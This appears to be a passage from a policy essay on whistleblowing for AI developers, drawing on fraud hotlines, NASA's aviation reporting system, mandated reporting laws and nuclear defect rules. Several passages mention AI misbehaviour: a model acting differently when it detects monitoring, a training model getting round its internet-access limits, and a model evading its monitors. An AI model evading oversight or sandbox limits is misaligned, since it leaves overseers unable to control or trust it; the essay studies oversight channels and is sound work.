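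The person who misbehaves can threaten in advance to punish the witness if anyone investigates. When every report leads to an investigation and nothing else does, this threat is easy to sustain, because he never has to carry it out as long as the witness stays silent. An investigator who responds too readily will therefore stop receiving reports, and may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the response partly random. If investigations sometimes happen without a report, the person making the threat must either punish witnesses who kept quiet or let some investigations go unpunished. Either way, silence no longer guarantees safety and the threat becomes less effective.

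*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about secret messages in general. The message must stay hidden, and the recipient's response must also make sense to someone who assumes he never received it.

Suppose all five people on a team have seen the engineer's transcripts. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them will report in any given quarter, and it suspects them equally. If the official visits only after reports, the company can be certain after a visit that someone reported, and each team member has a 20% chance of being that person. If he also visits in a random 20% of the quarters without a report, then by Bayes' rule a visit means only a 36% chance that anyone reported, or about 7% for each person. He would then make 18 visits without a report for every ten that follow one.

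Random visits give the engineer only limited protection. If she argued with her manager last month, the company may already put the chance that she will go to the regulator at 50%, and a visit would then raise its estimate that she did to 83%. Since most people complain internally first, this may be the usual case. A company willing to hold back share sales for all five wouldn't need to identify anyone. Random visits also don't protect her if the official asks for the exact transcripts she sent him, so he would have to request much broader records, such as all the team's test logs for the quarter.

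### How much cover randomness can buy

Boudreau and colleagues tested the idea on the Bangladeshi clothing workers. For some of them, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the workers said, so a worker whose answer leaked could blame the computer. The researchers could still work out the true rate. If the computer records a random 20% of answers as complaints and 24% of the final answers are complaints, then 5% of workers meant to complain. When asked directly, 1.8% of workers reported sexual harassment and 1.5% reported physical harassment. This method raised reports of sexual harassment by 271% and reports of physical harassment by 290%.

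These effects are very large and suggest that people had been too afraid to report most of the problem. An AI developer's board could use the method for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an employee has seen a serious test result left out of a safety report. It would show how common the problem was without exposing anyone who answered yes. It wouldn't work for the engineer's transcripts, because a computer can't invent a convincing account of what a model did the way it can invent a "yes".

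Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, apply the idea to audits of organisations, including AI developers. They assume the worst case, in which the company knows the auditor's method and sees every choice of whom to audit. Their guarantee limits how much a single report can change the probability of any outcome. If the limit is ten percentage points, a company that starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether someone reported can raise that chance to at most 55%.

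That much protection limits how much an auditor can use the reports. With five companies to choose from, an auditor who picks at random will choose the one with the most reports 20% of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that if he sometimes follows the reports and otherwise picks at random, he can choose that company at most 30% of the time under the same guarantee. They propose instead adding random noise to each company's running count of reports, auditing the company with the highest noisy count, and then restarting its count. For a single audit, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about four reports. The auditor would then choose a company ten reports ahead of the other four at least 85% of the time.

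But the engineer has only one report, and under this guarantee it can raise her company's chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points, whatever method the auditor uses. An auditor can't fully combine strong protection for a lone reporter with a quick response to her report. Strong protection may be the better choice when the concern is a slow pattern of odd behaviour. But it would be reckless to leave the audit to chance after the warning about Monday's sandbox test, so the tester would need legal protection instead.

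Richter and Kusner acknowledge that their method requires a trustworthy auditor, that it protects people less if they file several reports, and that they had no data from real audits. The method also doesn't protect against access logs, which could show an AI company who had opened the transcripts.

### When honest experts disagree

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model centres on a person who is misbehaving, but an AI company may sincerely believe that its AI system is safe. Its managers might then welcome an investigation, or they might punish the engineer because they think she is incompetent. Random visits can help hide her identity from the managers, but the official can't use them to tell whether she or the managers are right.

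Takáts's model and the thousand invented projects also assume that an investigation uncovers the truth. But experienced researchers may still disagree about a transcript after studying the logs for a month. Suppose the official's experts judge correctly only four times in five. If they call a project from the open channel hazardous, the chance that it is hazardous rises from 11% to 33%. If the official stopped the launch of every such project, he would be wrong twice as often as right. For a project reported under the fixed rule, the same verdict would raise the chance to 83%.

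Fixed rules have another advantage, because an official can check whether a company published a required test result without deciding what the result means. But the example favors fixed rules by assuming that a hazard leads to a reportable breach 30% of the time. For a kind of danger that lawmakers haven't foreseen, the figure could be close to zero. If it were 5%, the rule would catch one of the 20 hazards, and the official would have to rely on the open channel for the rest.

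## What the record of hotlines shows

Other industries have run open channels for decades, so there is some evidence on whether the concerns people report are real. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers found 40% of frauds, while internal audits found 16.5%. They cite a law review article about civil rights and AI, Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which first appeared in 2018.

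The numbers almost certainly go back to the 2016 edition of a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Tips revealed 39% of the 2,410 frauds in that edition, according to Risk & Compliance's *A Culture of Fraud*. According to a South African website, whistleblowing.co.za, tips revealed 29.6% of frauds at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 43.5% at larger ones, while internal audits revealed 12% and 18.6%. If about 32% of the cases came from small organisations, the overall figures would be 39% for tips and 16.5% for internal audits, which fits the quoted pair. The next edition, ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2018), fits less well, with 40% for tips and 15% for internal audits.

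### What the fraud survey counts

The ACFE asks its members about frauds they have investigated and how each was first detected. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips revealed 43% of them, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*.

Not all tips come from whistleblowers. CFO Brew (2024) reported that customers sent 21% of tips and vendors 11% in the 2024 edition. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reported that in 2026 employees sent 55% of tips, and that tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud. So employees' tips revealed about 24% of the frauds and internal audits around 15%. Employees still do better than auditors, but by much less than the usual comparison, which counts all tips, suggests.

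The survey also leaves out fraud that nobody found, so it can't show what share of all fraud insiders reveal. Supporters of an AI hotline would most like to know the equivalent share for AI companies.

The kind of fraud matters too. The median loss in the 2026 survey was only $104,000. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007) describes a study of large corporate frauds in which no single type of person detected more than 20% of cases. Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010) gives what appear to be the same study's results for 216 frauds between 1999 and 2004. Whistleblowers found 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5% and the SEC 6.6%. In health care, where the False Claims Act often pays people who report fraud against the government, whistleblowers found 41%.

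A colleague can notice someone padding invoices, but few people see the evidence when executives falsify the accounts. Hiding a bad test result at a frontier developer is probably more like falsifying accounts, so 17% may be a better guide than 43%.

Organisations with hotlines detect a larger share of frauds through tips and lose less to fraud, but neither of the two ACFE studies that report this shows that hotlines cause the difference. In the 2016 survey, tips revealed 47.3% of frauds at organisations with hotlines and 28.2% at those without. *Occupational Fraud 2022* gives a median loss of $100,000 with a hotline and $200,000 without, and frauds lasted 12 months instead of 18. In the 2024 edition, only 27% of companies with under 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 71% of all organisations. Small organisations also caught fewer frauds through tips in 2016, so part of the apparent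 effect of hotlines is probably due to size.

### Two million internal reports

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American public companies have had to give employees an internal channel for accounting concerns. The best data on these channels comes from a 2020 paper by the accounting professors Stubben and Welch, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They studied nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies. NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems, supplied the data but withheld employees' written text. Stubben and Welch used regressions to test whether companies that received more reports later had more or less legal trouble, controlling for other differences between the companies.

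Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from a 2018 draft, based on a little over 900 companies. A company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap between companies, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

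This result is surprising because a company with more problems should get both more reports and more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. But the companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used their systems less. In an interview with the law firm Constantine Cannon, Welch said firms with more reports are soliciting more of them. A company with careful managers might advertise its hotline and also avoid lawsuits, even if the reports achieved nothing. Regressions can control only for differences that researchers can measure. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, called the systems "a clear return on investment", which is more than a correlation can support. A convincing test would be to promote hotlines at randomly chosen companies and compare them with the rest.

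Human resources complaints, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of reports, and workplace safety concerns made up 8.1%. Accounting and financial concerns, the reason the law requires these channels, made up only 0.7%, though that was still around 14,000 reports. An AI company that opens a general hotline should expect to hear mostly about managers and colleagues.

The 2018 draft found no evidence that companies with busier internal reporting systems had more reports to regulators. This should reassure executives who fear that a hotline will encourage staff to report outside the company. It doesn't show that hotlines prevent leaks, which Bullock and Arnold hope a government hotline would do.

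Welch also argues in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that second-hand reports are more credible than people used to think. If he is right, a hotline shouldn't have turned away Kokotajlo's second-hand complaint about the Bing test.

### How many reports prove correct

NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work, but it also has more data than anyone else. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports from 2025, made to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate on record. In the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, and 44% of investigated reports proved wholly or partly correct (the substantiation rate).

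That rate is inflated, because NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information. If one case in five ended that way, about 35% of all reports would have proved correct. The rate also varies between organisations, from 8% to 83% even without the top and bottom tenth, which suggests that it depends heavily on how each organisation investigates and what it counts as correct.

Still, these figures make it hard to dismiss hotline reports as noise. The table gives NAVEX's 2025 results for some types of report, counted across all organisations.

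| Subject | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 3.8% | 21% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 4.6% | 41% | 45% |
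| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |

Investigators seem to confirm most reports when they can check a record or inspect something, and fewer when they have to judge a manager's motives. The engineer's strange transcripts fall in between, because an investigator could easily confirm that the model produced them but might never settle what they mean.

In the median organisation, half of named reports proved correct, compared with about a third of anonymous ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the subject of the reports rather than the reliability of the people making them. People mostly sign their names when they report threats and data leaks, but are much more likely to withhold them when they accuse someone of harassment.

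### Empty hotlines and lost callers

Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because the investigator can't phone the reporter. NAVEX's system lets reporters log back in to answer questions, but in the median organisation, the reporter returned even once for only 31% of anonymous reports. For the other 69%, the investigator had only the first message to work with. That may be enough for a complaint about stolen stock, but a report about a model's behaviour usually needs several rounds of questions about prompts, settings and test software.

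Some hotlines receive hardly any reports. About 16% of the organisations in NAVEX's data received fewer than 0.5 reports per 100 employees. The benchmark excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so it leaves out the least-used hotlines.

According to NAVEX's *Research*, compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. *Research* points out that a company can easily reach this goal by not telling employees about the hotline. It also cites a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. An AI company could meet a legal requirement to run a hotline without telling employees about it, although SB 53's notice requirement makes this somewhat harder.

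When reports arrive, companies may handle them slowly or badly. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, which may be too long if a launch is two weeks away. Retaliation complaints had the lowest substantiation rate of all 24 types that NAVEX tracks. Many of those complaints may have been wrong, but a company also has a conflict of interest when it investigates whether it punished a whistleblower.

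### Flight 514

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood in the same way and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United pilots had reported their near miss, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew. NASA (2021) says the pilots told their company, which had no way to share the information with other airlines. NASA (2016) says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also knew. *Secret is safe*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that NASA later set up, as saying the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

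This was an uncertain concern, much like those at AI companies. The crews had found the wording of an instruction confusing but could not have proved that anyone would die because of it.

In May 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme, which received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system could work only if someone else received the reports, since the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. The union wanted NASA to do it. NASA had no power to punish pilots and already had a group studying human error in aviation. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

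The rise from none to 400 reports a month is striking evidence that an independent recipient matters, though it may have had other causes. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, pushed for strong immunity when NASA took over, which must have encouraged some pilots. The FAA had also signed an agreement with NASA by 15 August 1975, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, so some pilots may have waited for the new system. Even so, the union objected specifically to sending reports to the FAA, and it presumably knew what its members feared.

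### What happens to a pilot's report

NASA runs ASRS, while the FAA pays for it and grants the immunity. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they think might be unsafe, and they don't need to show that anyone broke a rule.

The reporter gives a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter. ASRS then sends the strip back as proof that the person reported, deletes the name, address, date and time from its records, and destroys the original report. In the public database, "ZZZ" replaces the airport's name. ASRS says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

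The immunity covers people who report their own mistakes. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case involves no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

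The FAA also may not use the report itself to punish her, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, ASRS forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. About 42% of reports don't involve rule-breaking, according to AOPA, so many people report without needing immunity.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received more than two million by the end of that year. By then it had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to the FAA, airports and others who can. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA set out to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern.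 Pilots' complaints about glare from a solar power plant in the California desert eventually led the plant to change how it positioned its mirrors.

AOPA also credits ASRS reports with two larger changes. One is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks at critical points of a flight. The other is the phrase controllers use to tell pilots to hold their altitude before an approach, which addresses the kind of confusion behind the crash of Flight 514.

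NASA and a former director of the programme are the sources for most of these successes, which don't show how many accidents ASRS has prevented. The number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer, either. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that the reports are not a statistically valid dataset, though people often treat them as one. The individual fixes are easier to believe, because anyone can check whether the chart or the painted "X" was wrong. They show that a channel with no power to investigate or punish can still get hazards fixed if the people who receive its alerts are willing to act.

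### From pilots to AI engineers

Immunity like the FAA's would do little for an AI engineer. Pilots fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, but the engineer mainly fears her employer, and a government hotline can't stop the company from firing her.

Confidentiality is more useful to the engineer, but harder to provide. Thousands of pilots might receive a confusing instruction at an airport, so a report about "Airport ZZZ" can describe the hazard without identifying the pilot who filed it. But if only five people have seen the engineer's transcripts, removing enough detail to hide her might also remove everything an investigator could follow up.

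A stripped-down report could still help other companies. Suppose she reports that a model trained in a certain way behaved differently when it detected monitoring. An independent body could leave out the company, the model and the transcripts, and ask other developers to look for the same behavior. Nobody passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, and AI companies could easily fail to warn each other in a similar way, since they compete and guard their methods. An AI version of ASRS would therefore probably work best for hazards that could recur elsewhere, and worst for a danger confined to one unreleased model.

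An AI hotline could also copy the way ASRS handles names. Third Opinion and the EU AI Office let people stay anonymous but depend on them logging back in, which most anonymous reporters in NAVEX's data don't do. ASRS keeps the reporter's name just long enough to ask questions, then deletes it so that a court can't later force ASRS to hand it over. Some engineers will never give their name to anyone, and a good hotline should let them stay anonymous. Others might share their names confidentially for a short time if the people holding them were independent of their employer and any regulator.

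AI companies employ few people, which should make it easier to read reports carefully. ASRS had 28 full-time and part-time staff around the time it received 94,302 reports in 2017, or about 3,400 per staff member. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year, with fewer than one about product safety. If all the frontier developers had 20,000 employees between them, they would produce about 330 reports a year across all subjects. These estimates are rough, because NAVEX's organisations include many retailers and hospitals, but they suggest that even the AI Office's three dedicated readers could read all the reports. Investigating the serious ones would take many more people.

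Patterns are harder to see when a hotline receives few reports. ASRS analysts can notice a theme across hundreds of flights, while the staff of an AI hotline might get three similar reports in a year and have to decide whether they mean anything.

The lack of precedent is probably the biggest difference. ASRS analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience, so they know what an ordinary flight looks like. Company investigators can usually compare a complaint with a policy or a law. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new frontier model, so an AI hotline will probably leave more of its reports unresolved than NAVEX's customers do. Its staff could still notice when something odd happens and warn others before anyone agrees on how dangerous it is. Nobody did that in 1974, when something odd happened to one flight crew and the others weren't warned.

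## What the record of reporting duties shows

Pilots can choose whether to report safety problems to NASA, but American law requires teachers to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious payments, and firms that supply nuclear plants to report dangerous defects. People who want similar duties for AI can learn from decades of experience with these laws.

Much depends on whether the duty binds a company or an individual.

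### What employees say they would do

*The Incentives Matrix* (2010), by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, compared four ways the law can encourage employees to report illegal conduct. It can pay them, protect them from retaliation, require them to report, or make them liable if they don't. The study used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees.

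Offering a reward sometimes reduced reporting, possibly because of what psychologists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported because it was right may start to see the report as a transaction and decide the reward is too small. Feldman and Lobel concluded that money matters most when the misconduct doesn't strongly offend people. When it does, a legal duty may work as well as a payment.

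Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, also describes a consistent tendency for people to credit themselves with moral motives more readily than they credit others. A senator who would report a dangerous model out of conscience may therefore wrongly assume that engineers would do it only for money.

If these findings carry over to AI, a duty to report might be enough to make a tester disclose that a model could attack a hospital, but people may need a bounty to report that a company published its revised safety framework a week late.

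But nobody on the panel risked a visa or a million dollars in equity by answering, so some of those who said they would obey a duty to report might not. The surveys also dealt with illegal conduct, where an employee can tell what she has to report, whereas under a duty to report anything worrying she would have to guess what counts.

### When every adult must report

Individuals' duty to report child abuse has grown since the first American reporting laws in the 1960s. Those laws applied only to physicians and to serious injuries that didn't look accidental. Over the following decades, states added more professions and more kinds of harm, and some now require every adult to report suspected abuse, a rule researchers call universal mandated reporting.

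*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states with and without a universal duty to report, using data on 204,414 children reported in 2013 as possible victims of physical abuse. According to *Preventing Child Abuse*, a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the universal duty was not correlated with identifying more children at risk. Investigators were also less likely to confirm a report in states with the duty, and the difference was larger for reports from the general public than for those from professionals.

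States that adopt a universal duty may differ from the others in ways the study couldn't measure, so it helps to look at one state before and after a change. Pennsylvania widened its reporting duty and toughened the penalties for failing to report after the Jerry Sandusky scandal at Penn State University. ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023) found that, compared with the previous five years, the state investigated thousands more children as possible victims of sexual abuse, but the number of substantiated allegations did not rise.

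Child Trends, a research organisation, examined federal data on neglect for 2019. It used substantiation rates to measure accuracy and found that, overall, mandated reporting policies did not make reports of neglect more accurate.

Substantiation is an imperfect measure, because a caseworker may fail to prove real abuse, and a duty could still help a family that gets support without a formal finding. But the three studies used different methods and looked at different kinds of harm, and none found that a broader duty uncovered more of it. People who would have recognised serious abuse were probably reporting it already. The broader duty mostly added reports from people who weren't sure and had a reason to report just in case.

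Staff at a frontier developer know more about AI models than most adults know about child abuse, so a reporting duty on all of them might do somewhat better. It would still apply to recruiters and lawyers as well as red-teamers. An engineer with a few strange transcripts would have to decide whether they had to be reported, and she could be punished for deciding wrongly. The original duty on physicians is a more promising model, because it required trained people to report something they could recognise.

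### What banks send to the government

American banks, casinos and money-transfer firms have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction looks as if it might involve crime. The duty falls on the company. The number of reports filed rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total for the calendar year, 4.1 million, but calls that a record too.

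Few of these reports seem to start an investigation. FinCEN says that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these duties. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR, so SARs started about 10% of all the criminal arm's investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimates that the criminal arm opened 2,631 investigations in 2025. If so, SARs started about 275 of them, or about one for every 17,000 reports filed. Other agencies also open cases from SARs, so the true rate is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

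SARs look far more useful once an investigation is under way. In 88.6% of the cases the tax investigators opened, the main suspect already appeared in at least one filing under the Act, and about four in five of those cases involved a SAR. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to these filings, as were 15.1% of those into international terrorism. These figures may overstate how useful the filings are, because people who move a lot of money generate a lot of filings whether or not the filings help to catch them.

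FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 people who use its database, and 90% said the data helped them find new leads. The agency warns that the response rate was low, and people who find the database useless were presumably less likely to respond.

Official reviews have been less favorable. BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were at the Heart of the FinCEN Files* reported that in 2020 the GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the Treasury should do more to help law enforcement use SARs. In 2022 the GAO supported giving banks more feedback. *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions* (Baumann, 2022) reports that FinCEN replied that it couldn't provide comprehensive data because its officials weren't sure how other agencies used the reports. Banks therefore have little chance to learn which of their reports were useful, and little reason to file fewer.

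In 2025, FinCEN fined three firms a total of more than $1.3 billion for breaches of the Act, while a bank that files too many reports faces no comparable penalty. In Takáts's model, this imbalance leads to over-reporting.

### A clear rule can still produce unread reports

The duty to report every cash transaction above $10,000 avoids most of the problems with suspicious activity reports (SARs), because nobody has to judge whether the customer looks suspicious.

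Yet of the roughly 167 million such reports the GAO counted between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the annual number of reports by at least 90%.

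A report that nobody reads when it is filed can still be useful later. An investigator who gets a suspect's name in 2027 can search for reports of cash he deposited in 2024, when nobody had a reason to look at them. AI incident reports might serve a similar purpose. A regulator might not know what to make of a report that a model once evaded its monitors, but could look it up when another company's model does the same. The reports would need enough detail to compare, and an archive of them couldn't prevent the first accident.

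### Hospitals that don't notice the harm

Hospitals have both voluntary and mandatory reporting. In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended mandatory reports for deaths and serious injuries and voluntary ones for errors that did little or no harm. It hoped the mandatory reports would hold hospitals to account and the voluntary ones would help them learn.

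Under both kinds of reporting duty, most events go unreported. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department had medical reviewers look for injuries in the records of Medicare patients, then checked which ones had reached the hospitals' internal reporting systems. Staff had reported an estimated 14%. They hadn't recognised another 62% as something to report, and the remaining quarter or so were events they usually reported but hadn't this time.

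A second report that year, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, examined the duty many states place on hospitals to report such events. States required hospitals to report about 12% of the injuries nationally, but hospitals reported only about 1% of all the injuries. They therefore seem to have reported about one in twelve of the events the law covered, though the sample was too small for a precise ratio.

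The hospitals' own systems had missed most of the events that never reached the state, so the inspector general did not think the hospitals had hidden their mistakes. A hospital can't report an injury that no nurse or doctor has flagged, so in practice its duty to report depended on individual staff, most of whom had failed to see that anything reportable had happened.

This should worry supporters of fixed rules for AI, because SB 53's deadline also depends on the company discovering the incident.

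### How nuclear plants report defects

The nuclear industry has perhaps the best-designed duty of the group. A regulation called 10 CFR Part 21 applies to companies that run nuclear facilities or supply parts that matter to their safety. It sets out what happens when a company discovers that a part deviates from its technical requirements:

1. The company has 60 days to work out whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send an interim report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within those 60 days.
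2. If the deviation could create such a hazard, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days.
3. That person must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30.

A supplier that can't judge the danger itself must tell the customers who bought the part, so that they can.

Part 21 places a duty on the company and, sensibly, on its directors rather than its engineers. A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can be fined personally, but the engineer who found the fault cannot. The duty also applies early, because a substantial safety hazard is defined as a major reduction in the protection of the public, so nobody has to estimate deaths or wait for an accident.

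Even so, companies didn't always comply. In a 2011 audit, the NRC's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of American reactors normally did not report defects under Part 21 unless they also had to report an event under another rule. The inspector general blamed contradictory guidance. The companies disagreed about what the rule meant even though they were experienced and had inspectors on site.

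A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing an employee for raising a potential violation with the NRC or with her employer. The NRC can fine a company for retaliation or act against its licence, and the employee can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. The regulation also bans any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage her from going to the NRC, a protection similar to the SEC's Rule 21F-17 in securities law.

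### The nuclear regulator's open channel

Besides imposing reporting duties, the NRC accepts allegations from anyone. It defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, the NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. It substantiated 18% of those it closed about reactors, the bottom of a five-year range of 18% to 26%. For other users of nuclear material, such as fuel plants and hospitals, the figure was 39%, though some cases were still open.

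An 18% rate means the NRC looks into five or six reactor allegations for each one it confirms. A regulator can manage that with a few hundred reports, but not with 4.8 million.

The NRC also learns from the number of allegations. Its figures show four allegations from the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2023 and 21 in 2024. The agency treats such a jump as a possible sign that staff are afraid to raise problems with their managers, and it confirmed this problem in the plant's operations department. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal hotline reports tended to be healthier. More reports to the regulator may be a sign of trouble, since people often turn to an outsider when they have given up on their employer.

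Employees who said they had suffered retaliation did less well. Their complaints were the largest category of concerns in 2024, and by the end of April 2025 the NRC had substantiated none of them. Most of the cases that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take a year. Of the stronger complaints that the NRC had closed, 83% ended because the employee withdrew after the agency offered mediation or an investigation. Some of these employees may have settled privately or changed their minds, but the figure suggests that even a well-staffed regulator finds retaliation hard to prove.

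Companies report some of their own misconduct, too. In 2024, company representatives acting in their official capacity raised 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking. They have good reason to do so, because an NRC inspector may find the problem anyway. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 of the NRC's more serious enforcement actions in 2025, some against individuals, and says the agency uses enforcement partly to encourage companies to find and fix their own violations.

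### Should AI labs run like nuclear plants?

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works as models become more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

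Robinson wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. His best example appears in *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes. A model in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as it should have. The weak point was what happened after staff had the information.

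Robinson also says that, to his knowledge, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked professionally on keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses. He asks companies to hire such people and to invest in research on making models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models.

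His old job is relevant to disclosure rules because he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the writing of the current version of the framework OpenAI uses to manage severe risks. SB 53 requires much the same documents. If the person responsible for them thinks the company is still careless, publishing them can't be enough. He told Globes' readers through his essay that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from launch to launch that they had almost no time to consider deeper changes. A duty to publish a report at each release could add to that workload.

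The comparison with nuclear power has limits, and C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson admits he is still working out how to put it into practice. An engineer can check a valve against its specification, but nobody can write a specification for everything a frontier model should do. The equipment around the model is easier to specify. For example, a company could specify that a sandbox has no route to the internet, and a tester who found one would then have found a defect, even if nobody knew what the model would do with it. A nuclear-style rule for AI would also need a shorter limit than Part 21's 60 days, which would be far too slow for a test next Monday.

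### Three conditions, and the AI rules that meet them

The duties that worked best applied to events people could recognise, required reports to go to someone who could check them, and gave companies little reason to report everything just to be safe. The table shows whether each duty met these conditions. The judgements are rough, especially for hospitals, where the rules vary by state.

| Duty | Who has it | Recognisable event? | Can the recipient check? | Pressure to over-report |
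|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal child abuse reporting | Every adult | Often not | Yes, but at a high cost to families | High |
| Suspicious activity reports | Financial firms | No | Only a small share | High |
| Cash transaction reports | Financial firms | Yes | Yes | Low, but the threshold is out of date |
| State reporting of medical harm | Hospitals | Partly | Rarely, if staff missed the event | Low |
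| Nuclear defects (Part 21) | Companies and their directors | Mostly | Yes | Low |
| AI incidents under SB 53 | Frontier developers | Mostly, once harm has happened | Doubtful | Low |

California's incident rule meets the first condition fairly well, because a death or an injury is easy to recognise, although it may be harder to show that a stolen or uncontrolled model caused it. But three of the four kinds of incident are reportable only after the harm has happened, too late for a warning. Part 21 shows that a rule can require a report before anyone gets hurt, but it relies on technical standards of a kind that AI companies mostly don't have yet.

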